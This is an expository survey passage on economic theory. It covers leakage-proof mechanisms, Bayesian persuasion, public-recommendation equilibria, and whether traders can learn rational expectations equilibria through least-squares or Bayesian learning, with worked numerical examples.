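Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction, where the winner pays his own bid, have values drawn at random between 0 and 1. If neither bid leaks, each bidder bids half his value. A bidder with a value of 0.8 bids 0.4 and beats one with a value of 0.5, who bids 0.25. But if the second bidder sees the 0.4 bid first, he can bid 0.41 and win, although the object is worth less to him.

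In a second-price auction with private values, seeing another bid doesn't help a bidder, because bidding one's own value is optimal whatever the others do. A Dutch auction, in which the price falls until somebody accepts it, also works if the auctioneer asks the bidders one at a time, because there are then no simultaneous moves that could leak.

Häfner and colleagues call an equilibrium leakage-proof if players have no reason to use leaked information, whatever the pattern of leaks. They show that a designer who doesn't want leaks to affect players' expected payoffs needs such an equilibrium. To prove this, they consider leaks so rare that they hardly affect how other players behave. A player who saw a leak and could profit from it would then have a higher expected payoff than one who saw nothing.

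They also prove that an equilibrium is leakage-proof exactly when it is a *sequential posterior equilibrium*, meaning that at every stage play can reach, a player would still want to continue as planned if he saw all the other players' current moves. Every leakage-proof equilibrium has this property because one possible leak shows a player all those moves. The property is also sufficient. A player who sees only some of the moves averages over the rest, and if continuing as planned is best for him whatever the rest are, it is also best on average.

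The partners' unanimous vote is therefore leakage-proof, but the first round of bidding in Dubey and colleagues' market is not, because uninformed traders would change their bids if they saw the informed traders' bids.

Neither being leakage-proof nor being ex post optimal implies the other. In a Dutch auction, a bidder who accepts a price of 0.4 may regret it on learning that his rival's value was only 0.2, but he could not have learned that from a leaked move. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Choosing at random is ex post optimal because there are no private signals, but a player who sees the other's coin first can always win.

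A seller of a single object need not lose revenue to leaks, because a suitable Dutch auction earns as much as the best auction would if there were no leaks. With several units, the results are mixed. In an example with two bidders and two units that the seller must sell, a leakage-proof mechanism earns 4.244 on average, which is the maximum without leaks. The best mechanism in which honesty is each bidder's best choice whatever the other does earns 4.222.

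### Choosing the signals themselves

In *information design*, the designer chooses the players' signals, whereas so far he has decided only how players communicate the signals they already have. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed the case of a single receiver in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011).

Suppose an oil company wants an investor to finance a well. Both think there is a 30 percent chance of oil, and the investor pays only if the chance is at least 50 percent. The company chooses a geological test and must publish the result.

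The investor never pays without a test, and she pays 30 percent of the time with a perfect one. The company can do better with a test that is favourable for every well with oil and for three sevenths of dry wells. The result is favourable with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Half of the favourable results come from wells with oil, so the investor is just willing to pay when she sees one, which happens 60 percent of the time.

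She understands the test and updates her belief correctly. Her belief is 0.5 after a favourable result and 0 otherwise, which averages to her initial 0.3 when weighted by the probability of each result. (Kamenica and Gentzkow's example has the same numbers, but there a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a suspect and a judge decides whether to convict.) The only restriction on the designer is that the beliefs average to the initial one, because any set of beliefs that does so can be produced by some test. *Revealed Information* (2024) uses this to work out, from how often a person takes each action, what information he could have had.

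With several receivers, it is not enough that each one's beliefs average to the prior. Suppose a well is equally likely to have oil or be dry. A test could leave either of two investors certain of oil half the time and certain of a dry well the other half, but no pair of tests could always leave them certain of opposite things. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (2020) reduces the question of which combinations of beliefs are possible to a linear programme.

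A designer may also have to obtain information before he can disclose it. Piotr Dworczak examines this problem in *Mechanism Design with Aftermarkets* (2020). In his model, the winner of an auction may later resell the object or deal with other people who care how much he values it. If the auctioneer publishes the winning bid, a bidder with a value of 0.6 might bid 0.9 to get a better resale offer.

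Dworczak studies disclosure rules that reveal information about the winner only through the threshold he had to beat. In a second-price auction, for example, the auctioneer could publish the price. If the price is 0.4, resale buyers learn that the winner bid more than 0.4, but he can't impress them by bidding higher. With a single bidder, the best rule of this type reveals nothing about him, while with several bidders some disclosure may be better.

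### Stable outcomes in games

Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris extended information design to games with several players. They imagine a mediator who knows everything and privately recommends an action to each player. If every player is willing to follow the recommendation, the result is a *Bayes correlated equilibrium*. These equilibria are exactly the outcomes that could arise in a Bayesian equilibrium if the players had some additional information.

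*Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (Koh, 2023) makes the recommendations public instead. This can rule out many outcomes, even when the players have no private information. Suppose two restaurant chains each choose a small or a large branch. Each chain earns 6 if both branches are small and nothing if both are large. If only one is large, its chain earns 7 and the other earns 2. The mediator chooses with equal probability among the three outcomes that have at least one small branch.

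A chain that privately hears "small" thinks the other is equally likely to build small or large. It expects to earn 4 if it obeys and 3.5 if it builds large, so it obeys. But if the mediator publicly recommends two small branches, each chain would rather build large and earn 7. The chains then follow only recommendations for one branch of each size, and their average earnings fall from 5 to 4.5.

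Koh uses public recommendations to study markets in which firms can see one another's decisions and still don't change their own. One of his examples is a coffee chain that sees Starbucks open in a neighbourhood and infers that it must be a good location. To describe such situations, he adapts Radner's definition. An outcome function δ assigns probabilities to lists of the players' actions, *a* = (*a₁*, …, *aₙ*), for each joint signal. It is an REE of the game if, for every player *i* and every list of actions *a* that can occur,

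E[ *uᵢ*(*a*, *ε*) | *sᵢ*, *a* ] ≥ E[ *uᵢ*(*a′ᵢ*, *a*₋ᵢ, *ε*) | *sᵢ*, *a* ]

for every alternative action *a′ᵢ*. Here *ε* is the unknown state and *a*₋ᵢ stands for the other players' actions. The outcome function has replaced the price function, and players learn from actions instead of prices. The partners' votes meet this condition.

As in markets, an equilibrium may not exist. Matching pennies has none, because one player always wants to switch after seeing both coins. Suppose each player's payoff depends only on everyone's actions and his own part of the state, which he knows. Then the equilibria are the same as if everyone knew the whole state, because each player can see the others' actions and doesn't need to know the reasons for them.

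An economist studying such firms usually doesn't know what information they have. So Koh also defines a *Bayes stable equilibrium*, in which a mediator who knows the state publicly recommends an action to each player and nobody wants to deviate. He proves that these equilibria produce exactly the REE outcomes that could arise if the players knew at least what the economist assumes they know. When he applied the method to where McDonald's and Burger King open restaurants in the United States, the range of estimates consistent with the data had at most 5 percent of the volume it had under Bayes correlated equilibrium.

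That precision depends on assuming that the restaurants' locations have settled and that moving costs little compared with long-run profits. Koh's definition also shares a weakness with Radner's. Suppose two chains want to be in the same district, and only one knows which district is better. An outcome function can put both in the better district every time, and neither wants to move, but the definition doesn't explain how the uninformed chain got there. Green and Laffont's players, by contrast, must choose their messages using only their own signals.

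### What a designer needs

The oil company's test works only if the company can commit to reporting the result truthfully. After an unfavourable result, it would like to report a favourable one, and an investor who suspects this will ignore the report. A bidder who expects to resell must likewise trust the auctioneer not to publish his bid. A market price requires no such promise, but nobody can withhold it, whereas a designer could delay the two farmers' weather forecast until they had insured each other.

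The company must also know what the investor believes. If she thinks the chance of oil is 25 percent instead of 30, a favourable result from the same test raises her estimate only to 44 percent, so she never pays. A perfect test would still persuade her a quarter of the time. Some designs require less knowledge. Someone who proposes that the partners vote and go ahead only if both agree doesn't need to know their signals, their values or the cutoff of 0.5, because the partners can work out the cutoff themselves.

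A designer who knows enough can achieve outcomes that no REE can. In Kreps's economy, he could fix the price of *x* at 1 and publish how much trader 1 wants to hold. Trader 1 can't gain by misstating this quantity because the price is fixed. Trader 2 can infer the state from the quantity, so the market clears. But the designer has to know that the right price is 1, and the right price depends on both traders' tastes.

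Green and Laffont's theorem that designers can achieve very little when messages become public applies only to decisions without payments. When people can pay, outcomes can depend on their signals in much more detail, as in Reny and Perry's double auction.

Laffont had shown that partially revealing REE can be inefficient compared with the full set of Bayesian mechanisms. Green and Laffont propose comparing REE only with mechanisms that still work once people know the prices or other public parameters needed to run them. A mechanism that does better than the market only because it keeps this information secret would then no longer show that the market is inefficient.

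## Can traders learn the price relation from past data?

Grossman and Stiglitz suggested that traders could learn the price function from past prices and returns, much as a statistician would. But unlike a statistician studying rainfall, traders change the prices they are studying when they act on their estimates.

Bray and Savin (1986) point out in *Rational Expectations Equilibria, Learning, and Model Specification* that a regression with constant coefficients suits an outsider who observes a market already in equilibrium. While the traders inside the market are learning, each new estimate changes their orders, which changes the coefficient they are trying to estimate. The traders' constant-coefficient model is therefore wrong until they finish learning.

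The worked example with aligned tastes shows how large this effect can be. Each trader there spends his *a*, or his estimate of it, on good *x*. Suppose trader 2 believes that *a* equals *c* + *βp*. Total spending on *x* must equal 3*p*, so the price in each state is

*p* = (*a* + *c*)/(3 − *β*),

and the prices in the two states differ by 1/(3 − *β*). The true *a* differs by 1, so it actually rises by 3 − *β* for each unit of price. If trader 2 ignores the price (*β* = 0), a regression on the resulting data gives a slope of 3. If he believed that the slope was 2, the data would give 1. Only a belief of 1.5 produces data that confirm it, and that is the REE.

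The slope he believes in is the perceived relation, and the slope in the resulting data is the actual relation. Economists write *T* for the map from the perceived slope to the actual one. Here *T*(*β*) = 3 − *β*, and an REE is a fixed point of this map.

### Bray's dealers

Margaret Bray analysed such learning in a 1982 article. Lindh (1989), in *Lessons from Learning to Have Rational Expectations*, describes her model as the Grossman–Stiglitz market repeated forever, with new independent draws each period. Some traders are informed. The others, whom Bray calls dealers, forecast the asset's payoff from its price by ordinary least squares, the usual method of fitting a line to data. Each period has three steps:

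1. The dealers use their current estimates to forecast the payoff as *c* + *βP*, and order accordingly. Informed traders base their orders on *θ*, the part of the payoff they know.
2. The market clears at a price that depends on both groups' orders.
3. The asset pays, and the dealers add the new price and payoff to their data.

To find the map, suppose that the informed traders together demand *A*(*θ* − *P*) and the dealers demand *B*(*c* + *βP* − *P*), where *A* and *B* measure how strongly each group responds to an expected profit. If the supply is *x*, the market clears when

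[*A* + *B*(1 − *β*)] *P* = *Aθ* − *x* + *Bc*.

The price therefore reveals *Aθ* − *x*, as in the Grossman–Stiglitz model. Let *g* be the amount by which the expected payoff rises when *Aθ* − *x* is one unit higher. It doesn't depend on what the dealers believe. A price one unit higher means that *Aθ* − *x* is higher by *A* + *B*(1 − *β*), so the actual slope is

*T*(*β*) = *g*(*A* + *B*) − *gBβ*.

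Bray's parameter *k* is *gB* here. When *k* is positive, dealers who overestimate the slope make the true slope smaller. They treat a high price as very good news and keep buying, so the price moves further for the same news, and a given price change therefore reflects less news.

Bray studied two ways of learning. In the first, the dealers keep trading on the same estimate until they have enough data to know the actual slope exactly, and then all switch to it at once. Each switch multiplies their error by −*k*, so they reach the equilibrium only if −1 < *k* < 1. In the second, they update their estimate after every observation, and they need only *k* > −1 to reach the equilibrium. A new observation has little weight once there are many old ones, so the dealers move a small step towards the actual slope instead of jumping past the equilibrium.

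The difference matters in the two Grossman–Stiglitz markets from the section on costly information, where *k* is 0.08 with 74 percent of traders informed and 2.68 with 7.4 percent informed. The table shows the slopes dealers use under the first scheme if they start by ignoring the price and don't revise their estimate of the risk.

| | 74% informed | 7.4% informed |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 |
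| After one switch | 0.428 | 3.03 |
| After two switches | 0.395 | −5.10 |
| After three switches | 0.398 | 16.7 |
| Equilibrium | 0.397 | 0.824 |

The second scheme leads to the equilibrium in both markets. It always does so if supply is independent of *θ*, because *k* is then positive. For *k* to be below −1, supply would have to be large when the news is good. Total demand at the equilibrium would then rise with the price, so an equilibrium that fails Bray's second condition is strange.

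The first scheme is hard to take literally because all the dealers have to wait and then switch together, which, as Lindh notes, requires a formidable degree of coordination. The second is more realistic, but Bray's proof assumed that the dealers already knew the average price and return. Lindh reports that Albert Marcet and Thomas Sargent later confirmed Bray's result without this assumption.

### A price that depends on its own forecast

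A simpler model shows how long learning can take. The price in each period is

price = *a* + *b* × expected price + noise,

where *a* and *b* are constants and traders expect the average of all past prices. Marcet and Sargent (1989), in *Convergence of Least Squares Learning Mechanisms in Self-Referential Linear Stochastic Models*, credit this model to a 1983 paper by Bray. If farmers plant more when they expect a high price, *b* is negative. If buyers hope to resell, it is positive. In Bray and Savin's version, traders forecast the price from an observable variable such as the weather. They then have to learn a slope instead of an average, but the algebra is the same.

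If traders expect a price of *β*, the average price is *T*(*β*) = *a* + *bβ*. In equilibrium the two are equal, so the average price is *a*/(1 − *b*), which is 10 when *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.9. Traders who expect 8 then see prices that average 8.2, so they raise their forecast. If *b* were 1.1 and *a* were −1, the equilibrium price would still average 10, but traders who expected 11 would see prices that average 11.1 and move their forecast further from 10. Marcet and Sargent show that the forecast converges to the equilibrium with probability one if *b* < 1 and with probability zero if *b* > 1.

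When *b* is 0.9, traders who are wrong by 2 see prices that differ from their forecast by only 0.2 on average. Each new price moves their forecast by 1/*t* of this smaller gap, where *t* is the number of prices so far. Ignoring noise, each price multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by 1 − (1 − *b*)/*t*. Over many periods, the distance shrinks in proportion to *t* to the power −(1 − *b*).

| *b* | How many times as much data halves the initial error |
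|---|---|
| −1 | 1.4 |
| 0 (no feedback) | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 1,024 |
| 0.99 | about 10³⁰ |

So if *b* is 0.9 and the traders have a year of data, they need about a thousand years of data to halve their error. Early random shocks fade just as slowly, because they move the average in the same way. Two otherwise identical markets that start with different prices could therefore keep different prices for a very long time. When *b* is 1.1, the error grows instead, but it also takes about a thousand times as much data to double, so the theorem may be little help in predicting what anybody would observe when *b* is close to 1.

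The traders' forecasts are also predictably wrong while they are learning. QuantEcon's *Adaptation in Artificial Economies* simulates the model with *a* = 5, *b* = 0.7 and an initial forecast of 8. The equilibrium price is 16.67. Without noise, the forecast would be 13.4 after ten prices, 15.0 after a hundred and 15.8 after a thousand. After a hundred prices, the next would average 15.5, not the 15.0 that traders forecast, so an outsider who understood how they were learning could forecast better than they do.

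Lindh reports that Bray and Savin simulated their model and applied standard statistical tests to the data to see whether traders would notice the coefficient changing. When learning was fast, the tests rarely detected the change. They were more likely to detect it when the feedback was close to the unstable range or the traders started out very confident in a wrong belief. Traders who detected the change would learn that their model was wrong but not what to replace it with, so it is unclear what they should do next.

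### Actual minus perceived

Marcet and Sargent replaced the separate proofs for such models with a general method, which they took from the control engineer Lennart Ljung. After *t* observations, least squares moves an estimate by about

(1/*t*) × (*T*(*β*) − *β* + noise).

The steps become smaller and the noise averages out, so in the long run the estimate follows the differential equation

d*β*/d*τ* = *T*(*β*) − *β*,

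which is the actual relation minus the perceived one. The variable *τ* is the sum of the step sizes 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*t*, which is roughly the logarithm of *t*, as QuantEcon's *Least Squares Learning in Self-Referential Models* explains. Going from 10 observations to 100 therefore counts for as much as going from 100 to 1,000. In the one-line model, the solution shrinks like exp(−(1 − *b*)*τ*), which gives the power of *t* in the table above.

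Under some regularity conditions, estimates can converge only to rational expectations equilibria, where *T*(*β*) = *β*. For estimates to converge to an equilibrium, it must also be stable. With a single coefficient, this means that the slope of *T* at the equilibrium is below 1, so that a belief slightly too high produces data that lower it. With several coefficients, all the eigenvalues of the matrix of *T*'s derivatives must have real parts below 1. If any real part is above 1, the estimates converge to that equilibrium with probability zero. The theorem doesn't cover the case where the largest real part equals 1. Evans and Honkapohja call this property expectational stability and use it to study learning in models with many equilibria.

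Stability guarantees convergence only if the estimates stay close enough to the equilibrium, and a few unlikely observations can push them far away. In the market with 7.4 percent informed traders, if dealers believed the slope was above 1.13, total demand would rise with the price. Marcet and Sargent therefore often add a "projection facility", which makes traders ignore any observation that would push their estimates out of a chosen range. This is more a mathematical device than a description of traders, although people do sometimes dismiss data that contradict their firm beliefs.

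Learning can fail, as it does in Kreps's economy, which has no REE. Suppose trader 2 again believes that his *a* equals *c* + *βp*. The prices still differ by 1/(3 − *β*), but his *a* is now lower in the state with the higher price, so the actual slope is *T*(*β*) = *β* − 3. The actual slope is always 3 below the one he believes in, so the map has no fixed point and his estimate falls forever.

If each round of trading contains one session in each state and trader 2 starts by ignoring the price, the gap between the two prices is 0.33 at first, 0.12 after ten rounds, 0.08 after a hundred and 0.06 after a thousand. By then he spends 1.91 on *x* in state 1 and 1.09 in state 2, compared with 2 and 1 if he knew the state. He never reaches an equilibrium, but he does fairly well because the prices converge so slowly that he can still tell them apart. If he ruled out slopes below −10, his estimate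 would get stuck at −10. Marcet and Sargent warn that a projection facility can have this effect when the differential equation points outside the permitted range.

### Groups that see different things

In Bray's model, the informed traders already know all they need, so only the uninformed traders have to learn. In *Convergence of Least-Squares Learning in Environments with Hidden State Variables* (Marcet and Sargent, 1989), two groups observe different variables, and each runs its own regression. Each group's forecasts affect the data that both groups use.

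The actual relation may now involve variables that a group can't see, so its members can't learn all of it. Marcet and Sargent replace *T* with a map *S*, which gives the best linear forecast each group could make from the variables it can see, when both groups act on their current beliefs. An equilibrium is a fixed point of *S*, and the estimates follow the equation d*β*/d*τ* = *S*(*β*) − *β*. The same theorems about limits and stability apply.

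Their example comes from Robert Townsend. Firms in two industries must decide how much capital to build before they know future prices. Demand in both industries has a common component that nobody observes directly. The industries don't trade with each other, but a high price in one suggests that the common component is high, so firms in the other use it to forecast their own price. The first industry's price in turn depends on what its firms inferred from the second industry's price, which leads to an endless chain of forecasts of forecasts.

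In Marcet and Sargent's version, firms avoid this chain by regressing next period's values of the variables they see on this period's values. This gives 18 coefficients for the two industries together, too many to analyse by hand. Marcet and Sargent computed equilibria for five sets of parameter values and found all of them locally stable. But the estimates would not have converged if all firms had jumped to the newly implied coefficients, as in Bray's first scheme. In the most extreme case, each jump would have reversed one kind of error and made it more than 60 times as large. The computation worked only when each step moved the coefficients one percent of the way toward the newly implied values.

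The firms learn an equilibrium relative to the variables that the theorist lets them use, which isn't quite the one Townsend had in mind. Their regressions use only the latest values, and older data would still help predict their forecast errors. Marcet and Sargent note that adding any finite number of past periods wouldn't entirely remove this predictability.

### What the traders must already know

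Bray's dealers already know that the payoff depends linearly on the price, so they only have to estimate the line. Real traders also have to decide which variables matter, and they may not discover from the data that they chose badly.

Suppose the price is *x* + *y* + 0.5 × expected price + noise, where *x* and *y* are independent variables with mean zero and the same variance. Traders who use both variables in their forecasts learn that the price is 2*x* + 2*y* plus noise, which is the full REE. But suppose all of them use only one variable.

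| Variable the traders use | Their forecast | Actual price, apart from noise |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | 2*x* | 2*x* + *y* |
| *y* | 2*y* | *x* + 2*y* |

If all traders forecast with *x* alone, then *x* is the better single predictor, because their forecasts have doubled its effect. The same is true of *y*. A trader who compared the two variables would therefore have no reason to switch, although he would forecast better with both. Branch and Evans (2010), in *Asset Return Dynamics and Learning*, find multiple equilibria in an asset market where traders use forecasting models with too few variables, even though they select these models by how well they perform.

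Lindh describes work by Michael Woodford in which people are willing to believe that an otherwise irrelevant "sunspot" variable affects prices. Their learning can then lead to an equilibrium in which it does, and the equilibrium without sunspots may be unstable.

Fourgeaud, Gourieroux and Pradel let traders regress on any fixed set of variables, without knowing the model. Lindh reports that the traders' forecasts still converge, even if the chosen variables are only weakly related to the ones that drive the market. But different choices lead to different equilibria, so convergence doesn't show that traders will choose the right variables.

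Norman (2012), in *Learning Within Rational-Expectations Equilibrium*, drops the assumption that people know the form of the model. Instead, people act on hypotheses about how the data arise, and occasionally make random decisions. From time to time, each person collects a sample to test their hypothesis, and picks another at random if it fails. Norman proves that if the samples are large enough and everyone cares about forecasting well, the economy spends almost all of its time close to an REE. This is because large samples usually lead people to reject false hypotheses and keep nearly true ones, so the economy stays near an REE much longer than it stays away from one.

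This answers the objection that learners treat a changing world as constant, because people in Norman's model keep testing after they have found a hypothesis that works. But they may have to search for a very long time, and the theorem doesn't limit how long. The set of possible hypotheses must also contain the correct one for any way that people might behave. A richer set makes this more plausible, but Norman notes that it also makes his assumption about the power of the tests harder to satisfy. Everybody in his model sees the same data, so it doesn't address how traders infer one another's private signals.

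### Errors that don't fade

Traders could learn faster by giving recent data more weight. In the one-line model with *b* = 0.9, suppose they always move their forecast 5 percent of the way towards the latest price. The error then halves every 138 periods, however long the market has been open. But the forecast never settles, because the latest random shock always has the same influence. In the long run it varies around the equilibrium with a standard deviation half that of the noise in the price. Marcet and Sargent allow traders to favour recent data, but only to a degree that shrinks to zero over time, since otherwise the estimates wouldn't converge.

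Learning can be slow even when traders use the right model. *How Fast Do Rational Agents Learn?* (Vives, 1993) studies rational traders who each have imprecise private information and learn an unknown value from market prices. After *n* periods, their typical error is proportional to *n* to the power −1/6, so they need 64 times as many periods to halve it, compared with four times as many if they had independent observations. Learning slows because traders rely less on their own signals as past prices become more informative, so each new price adds less information. If the precision of what prices reveal is *h*, the weight on a private signal falls roughly like 1/*h* and the precision that a new price adds falls like 1/*h*², so *h* grows only with the cube root of time.

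Goldbaum's *Self-Organization and the Persistence of Noise in Financial Markets* simulates a related effect in a market without noise in supply. Some traders use private signals about the next dividend, and others run regressions on the price. A correct regression is the better source because the price combines many signals, so traders keep switching to regressions and the share who use signals falls towards zero. The regressions become more accurate, but the errors in the price don't shrink.

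Bray's model suggests that this is because a smaller mistake can distort the price when more traders rely on it. If all the dealers overestimate the payoff by 0.1 at every price, the price rises by 0.02 in the market where 74 percent of traders are informed. It rises by 0.33 where only 7.4 percent are informed, because the few informed traders can't do much to correct it and the other dealers take the higher price as good news.

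Learning may nevertheless help explain why people trade. QuantEcon's *Adaptation in Artificial Economies* includes a version of Tirole's market in which traders have to learn what the price means. Rational traders in that market wouldn't trade on their private information, but learners do until their mistakes fade.

### Which learning rule?

All these results depend on the learning rule the theorist chose. Bray's two schemes use the same regression on the same kind of data, yet they lead to opposite results in one of the markets above. Lindh asks how a rational trader could choose a rule. The best rule depends on how costly mistakes are and how easily he can correct them, but he would know this only after he had learned.

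Lindh thinks economists use these models mainly to test equilibria, not to describe how people learn. An equilibrium is a poor prediction if traders who make small mistakes and correct them in a reasonable way move away from it. This test is sensible, but more than one equilibrium can pass it. In some nonlinear models that Evans and Honkapohja study, stable and unstable equilibria alternate, so about half of them pass. With one coefficient, they alternate because if the slope of *T* is below 1 where its graph crosses the line *T*(*β*) = *β*, it must normally be above 1 at the next crossing. Which stable equilibrium the traders reach then depends on where they start and on chance.

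More sophisticated traders don't necessarily learn better. In a model by Roman Frydman, each firm knows its own costs but not its competitors', so its best forecast of the price depends on what the other firms expect on average. Lindh reports that when firms receive information about this average expectation and revise their forecasts before deciding how much to produce, the forecasts may fail to converge. If demand responds too little to the price, they diverge with probability one. Marcet and Sargent found that forecasts in the same model do converge if firms ignore one another's forecasts and just run regressions.

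## Do fully rational traders reach the equilibrium?

Traders who run regressions treat a changing market as if it were constant. A fully rational trader would assign probabilities to everything he doesn't know, including how other traders are learning, and revise them by Bayes' rule. *Rational Learning and Rational Expectations* (Bray and Kreps, 1987) studies such traders.

### Learning how bold the informed trader is

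QuantEcon's *Rational Learning and Rational Expectations* works through their main example. Two traders start every period with one unit each of a risky asset, which pays a signal *s* plus an unpredictable error with variance σ². Only one of them sees *s*. Both have constant risk aversion, but the uninformed trader doesn't know how risk-averse the other is. Let *θ* be the informed trader's risk tolerance, the inverse of his risk aversion. At price *p* he holds

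*x* = *θ*(*s* − *p*)/σ².

The uninformed trader knows his own holding and that there are two units in total, so he knows the informed trader's holding, *x*. If he also knew *θ*, he could calculate the signal exactly from *s* = *p* + σ²*x*/*θ*. Suppose that σ² is 1 and the informed trader holds 4/3 units at a price of 1. The signal is then 1.67 if *θ* is 2, but 2.33 if *θ* is 1, because a more cautious trader needs better news to hold the same amount.

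Each period's return provides some evidence about *θ*. If the informed trader keeps holding 4/3 units, the asset pays on average 0.67 more than its price when *θ* is 2 and 1.33 more when *θ* is 1. In QuantEcon's simulation, *θ* is 2 and the uninformed trader initially considers all values between 0.5 and 4 equally likely. Over 200 periods, his beliefs concentrate around 2, with a remaining uncertainty of about 0.15, and both traders' holdings approach what they would be if the uninformed trader knew *θ*.

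His beliefs have to settle down eventually. Suppose he thinks there is a 40 percent chance that *θ* is below 1.5. He can't expect this estimate to be 50 percent tomorrow, because he would already have raised it. Since he can't predict the changes in his estimate, they are uncorrelated, so the expected squares of all future changes add up to at most 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. An estimate that moved by one percentage point every period would reach this limit in 2,400 periods.

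This argument works in any market, but it doesn't imply that beliefs settle on the truth. For that, the trader must give some initial probability to values close to the true *θ*, and Bray and Kreps need three further conditions:

- A small change in beliefs must have only a small effect on demand. Bray and Kreps consider this the most delicate step. In Kreps's economy, for instance, demand jumps when two equal prices move slightly apart.
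- The signals must come independently from the same distribution every period, so that the trader can learn how often each price occurs.
- Different values of *θ* must lead to different distributions of prices.

The last condition can fail harmlessly. With two informed traders, the full communication price depends only on the sum of their risk tolerances. An uninformed trader may learn that the sum is 3 without learning whether the two tolerances are 1 and 2 or both 1.5, but he needs only the sum to infer the signal from the price.

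### What these traders already know

Bray and Kreps's trader doesn't know *θ*, but for every possible *θ* he knows which prices would follow from each signal at each stage of his learning. In effect, Bray and Kreps add *θ* to the things that prices may reveal and assume an REE of this larger economy. They call this learning *within* a rational expectations equilibrium, as opposed to learning *about* one, as Bray's dealers did when they had to estimate the relation between price and payoff while their own orders were changing it.

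Learning within an equilibrium therefore can't explain how traders came to know the price function. It also requires them to know a more complicated function, because prices now depend on beliefs as well as signals. QuantEcon notes that the prices have no closed-form solution even with two traders.

A single uninformed trader mainly needs to know the informed trader's demand formula. If there are two uninformed traders, A and B, then when the price rises, A can't tell whether the signal was good or B has changed his mind about *θ*. To tell which, A must know what B believed at the start. If A doesn't, he needs probabilities for B's possible initial beliefs, and B needs probabilities for A's. B's orders then depend on what B thinks A believes about him, so A needs beliefs about that too.

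*Rational Expectations and Rational Learning* (Blume and Easley, 1993) describes this regress of beliefs about beliefs. One can define the set of all such beliefs consistently, but it is very large, and people who update by Bayes' rule often fail to learn the truth when the set of possibilities is that large.

### Knowing the parameter but not the future

Even a trader who learns the truth may be unable to use it. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, a point starts at an unknown position *x₀* between 0 and 1. Each period, it moves from its current position *x* to 2*x* if *x* is at most 0.5, and to 2 − 2*x* otherwise. An observer knows this rule but learns each period only which half of the interval the point is in.

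Suppose the point starts at 0.3. It then moves to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, so the observer hears "lower, upper, upper, lower". He now knows that *x₀* was between 0.25 and 0.3125, but the next position is 16*x₀* − 4, which could be anything from 0 to 1. After 20 reports he knows *x₀* to within a millionth and still can't predict which half comes next, because each report halves his error, but the next move doubles it again.

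Blume and Easley haven't built a market with this property, partly because it is hard to construct equilibria that don't reveal everything in the first period. But they expect the same problem to arise in markets.

A trader's forecasts become correct if he gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability in reality. This requirement is strong because it applies to events that involve the whole infinite sequence of prices. It holds, for example, if he considers only a finite number of models and one of them is true.

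If traders consider a rich set of models, Bayes' rule guarantees only that they expect their beliefs to converge to some limit. They learn to forecast correctly if they consider a short list of models that includes the true one, but only because the theorist chose the list. Economists had turned to Bayesian learning to avoid such arbitrary assumptions.

Bayesian learning also fails if traders follow Bayes' rule only approximately. Suppose two states are equally likely each period, and a trader is unsure whether state 1 has a probability of 0.5 or 0.6. If he starts undecided and each state occurs 100 times, Bayes' rule makes him 98 percent sure of the truth. If he instead gives each new observation 5 percent too much weight and his previous beliefs 5 percent too little, the probability he assigns to the truth never settles and mostly stays between 44 and 75 percent, however much data he has.

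### Can the market learn instead?

Blume and Easley suggest that economists expect less from individual learning and pay more attention to which traders accumulate wealth. In their example, one asset pays a dollar in state 1 and another pays a dollar in state 2. Traders with logarithmic utility divide their investments between the two in proportion to the probabilities they assign to the states. Each asset's price, as a share of the sum of the two prices, is then the average of the traders' probabilities for its state, weighted by their wealth.

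Suppose trader A always believes that state 1 has a probability of 0.5, trader B always believes that it is 0.6, and they start with equal wealth. The first asset costs 0.55. If state 1 occurs, A's share of the wealth falls to 0.5 × 0.5/0.55 = 45 percent. If state 2 occurs, it rises to 56 percent. A Bayesian who initially considered the two beliefs equally likely would give A's belief the same probabilities after one observation, since the formula is the same. If each state occurs 100 times, A ends up with 98 percent of the wealth, and the price is close to the true probability, although neither trader has learned anything.

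If nobody has the right belief, the market selects the one closest to the truth. Distance here is *relative entropy*, the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of what happens and the probability the trader gave it. It is 0.020 for a belief of 0.6 and 0.005 for a belief of 0.55. A trader who believes 0.55 would therefore displace B, and the price would settle at 0.55, which is still wrong.

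The result also depends on how much people save. If A saves 95 percent of his wealth each period and B saves 98 percent, B owns 89 percent of the wealth after the same 200 periods, and in the long run the price is 0.6. B needs to save only about 2 percent more than A to make up for his mistake. For the result to hold, accurate traders would therefore have to save as much as the others, and Blume and Easley doubt they would if information were costly.

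With other utility functions, the market selects traders who make good decisions, even if their beliefs are wrong. A trader whose unusual attitude to risk happens to offset his mistaken belief may do better than one who knows the truth. The price would then be right, but not because anyone had rational expectations.

This is a useful alternative to assuming that everybody is a perfect Bayesian, but it does little to explain how traders learn what prices reveal. Nobody in the example has private information, and the true probability stays the same regardless of who holds the wealth. When traders disagree about what a high price means, what it means depends on how wealth is divided among them. A trader's theory may be the best at first but not after he comes to dominate the market.

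### Testing theories inside the market

Norman uses Bray and Kreps's terms to criticise least-squares learning. He describes his own hypothesis-testing learners as learning within an equilibrium, but the objection to Bray and Kreps doesn't apply to these learners because they don't know the equilibrium's price relation in advance.

In exchange, Norman drops the assumption that traders are fully rational. When one trader picks a new hypothesis at random, the data that the others use to test theirs change, so reaching an equilibrium may require a long run of lucky choices. The economy still spends most of its time near an equilibrium because, as the samples grow, the chance of rejecting a nearly true hypothesis shrinks faster than the chance of such a run. The proof requires that no trader's samples be too much larger than any other's.

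The occasional random decisions in Norman's model also matter because they can lead agents to reject a wrong theory. In one of his examples, a government has a wrong theory of how inflation affects unemployment, and the policy it chooses produces data that fit the theory. With least-squares learning, the government would never abandon the theory. In Norman's model, its random decisions eventually produce data that don't fit, so it rejects the theory.

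### Can traders reason their way there?

Perhaps traders can reach the equilibrium by reasoning alone, without any data. John Muth argued that people make correct forecasts because it is in their interest. Guesnerie (1992), in *An Exploration of the Eductive Justifications of the Rational-Expectations Hypothesis*, replies that the correct forecast depends on what others forecast, and they may be wrong. He asks what traders could work out if everyone's rationality and the workings of the market were common knowledge, in the sense used in the no-trade theorem. If the REE is the only outcome that survives this reasoning, economists call it *eductively stable*.

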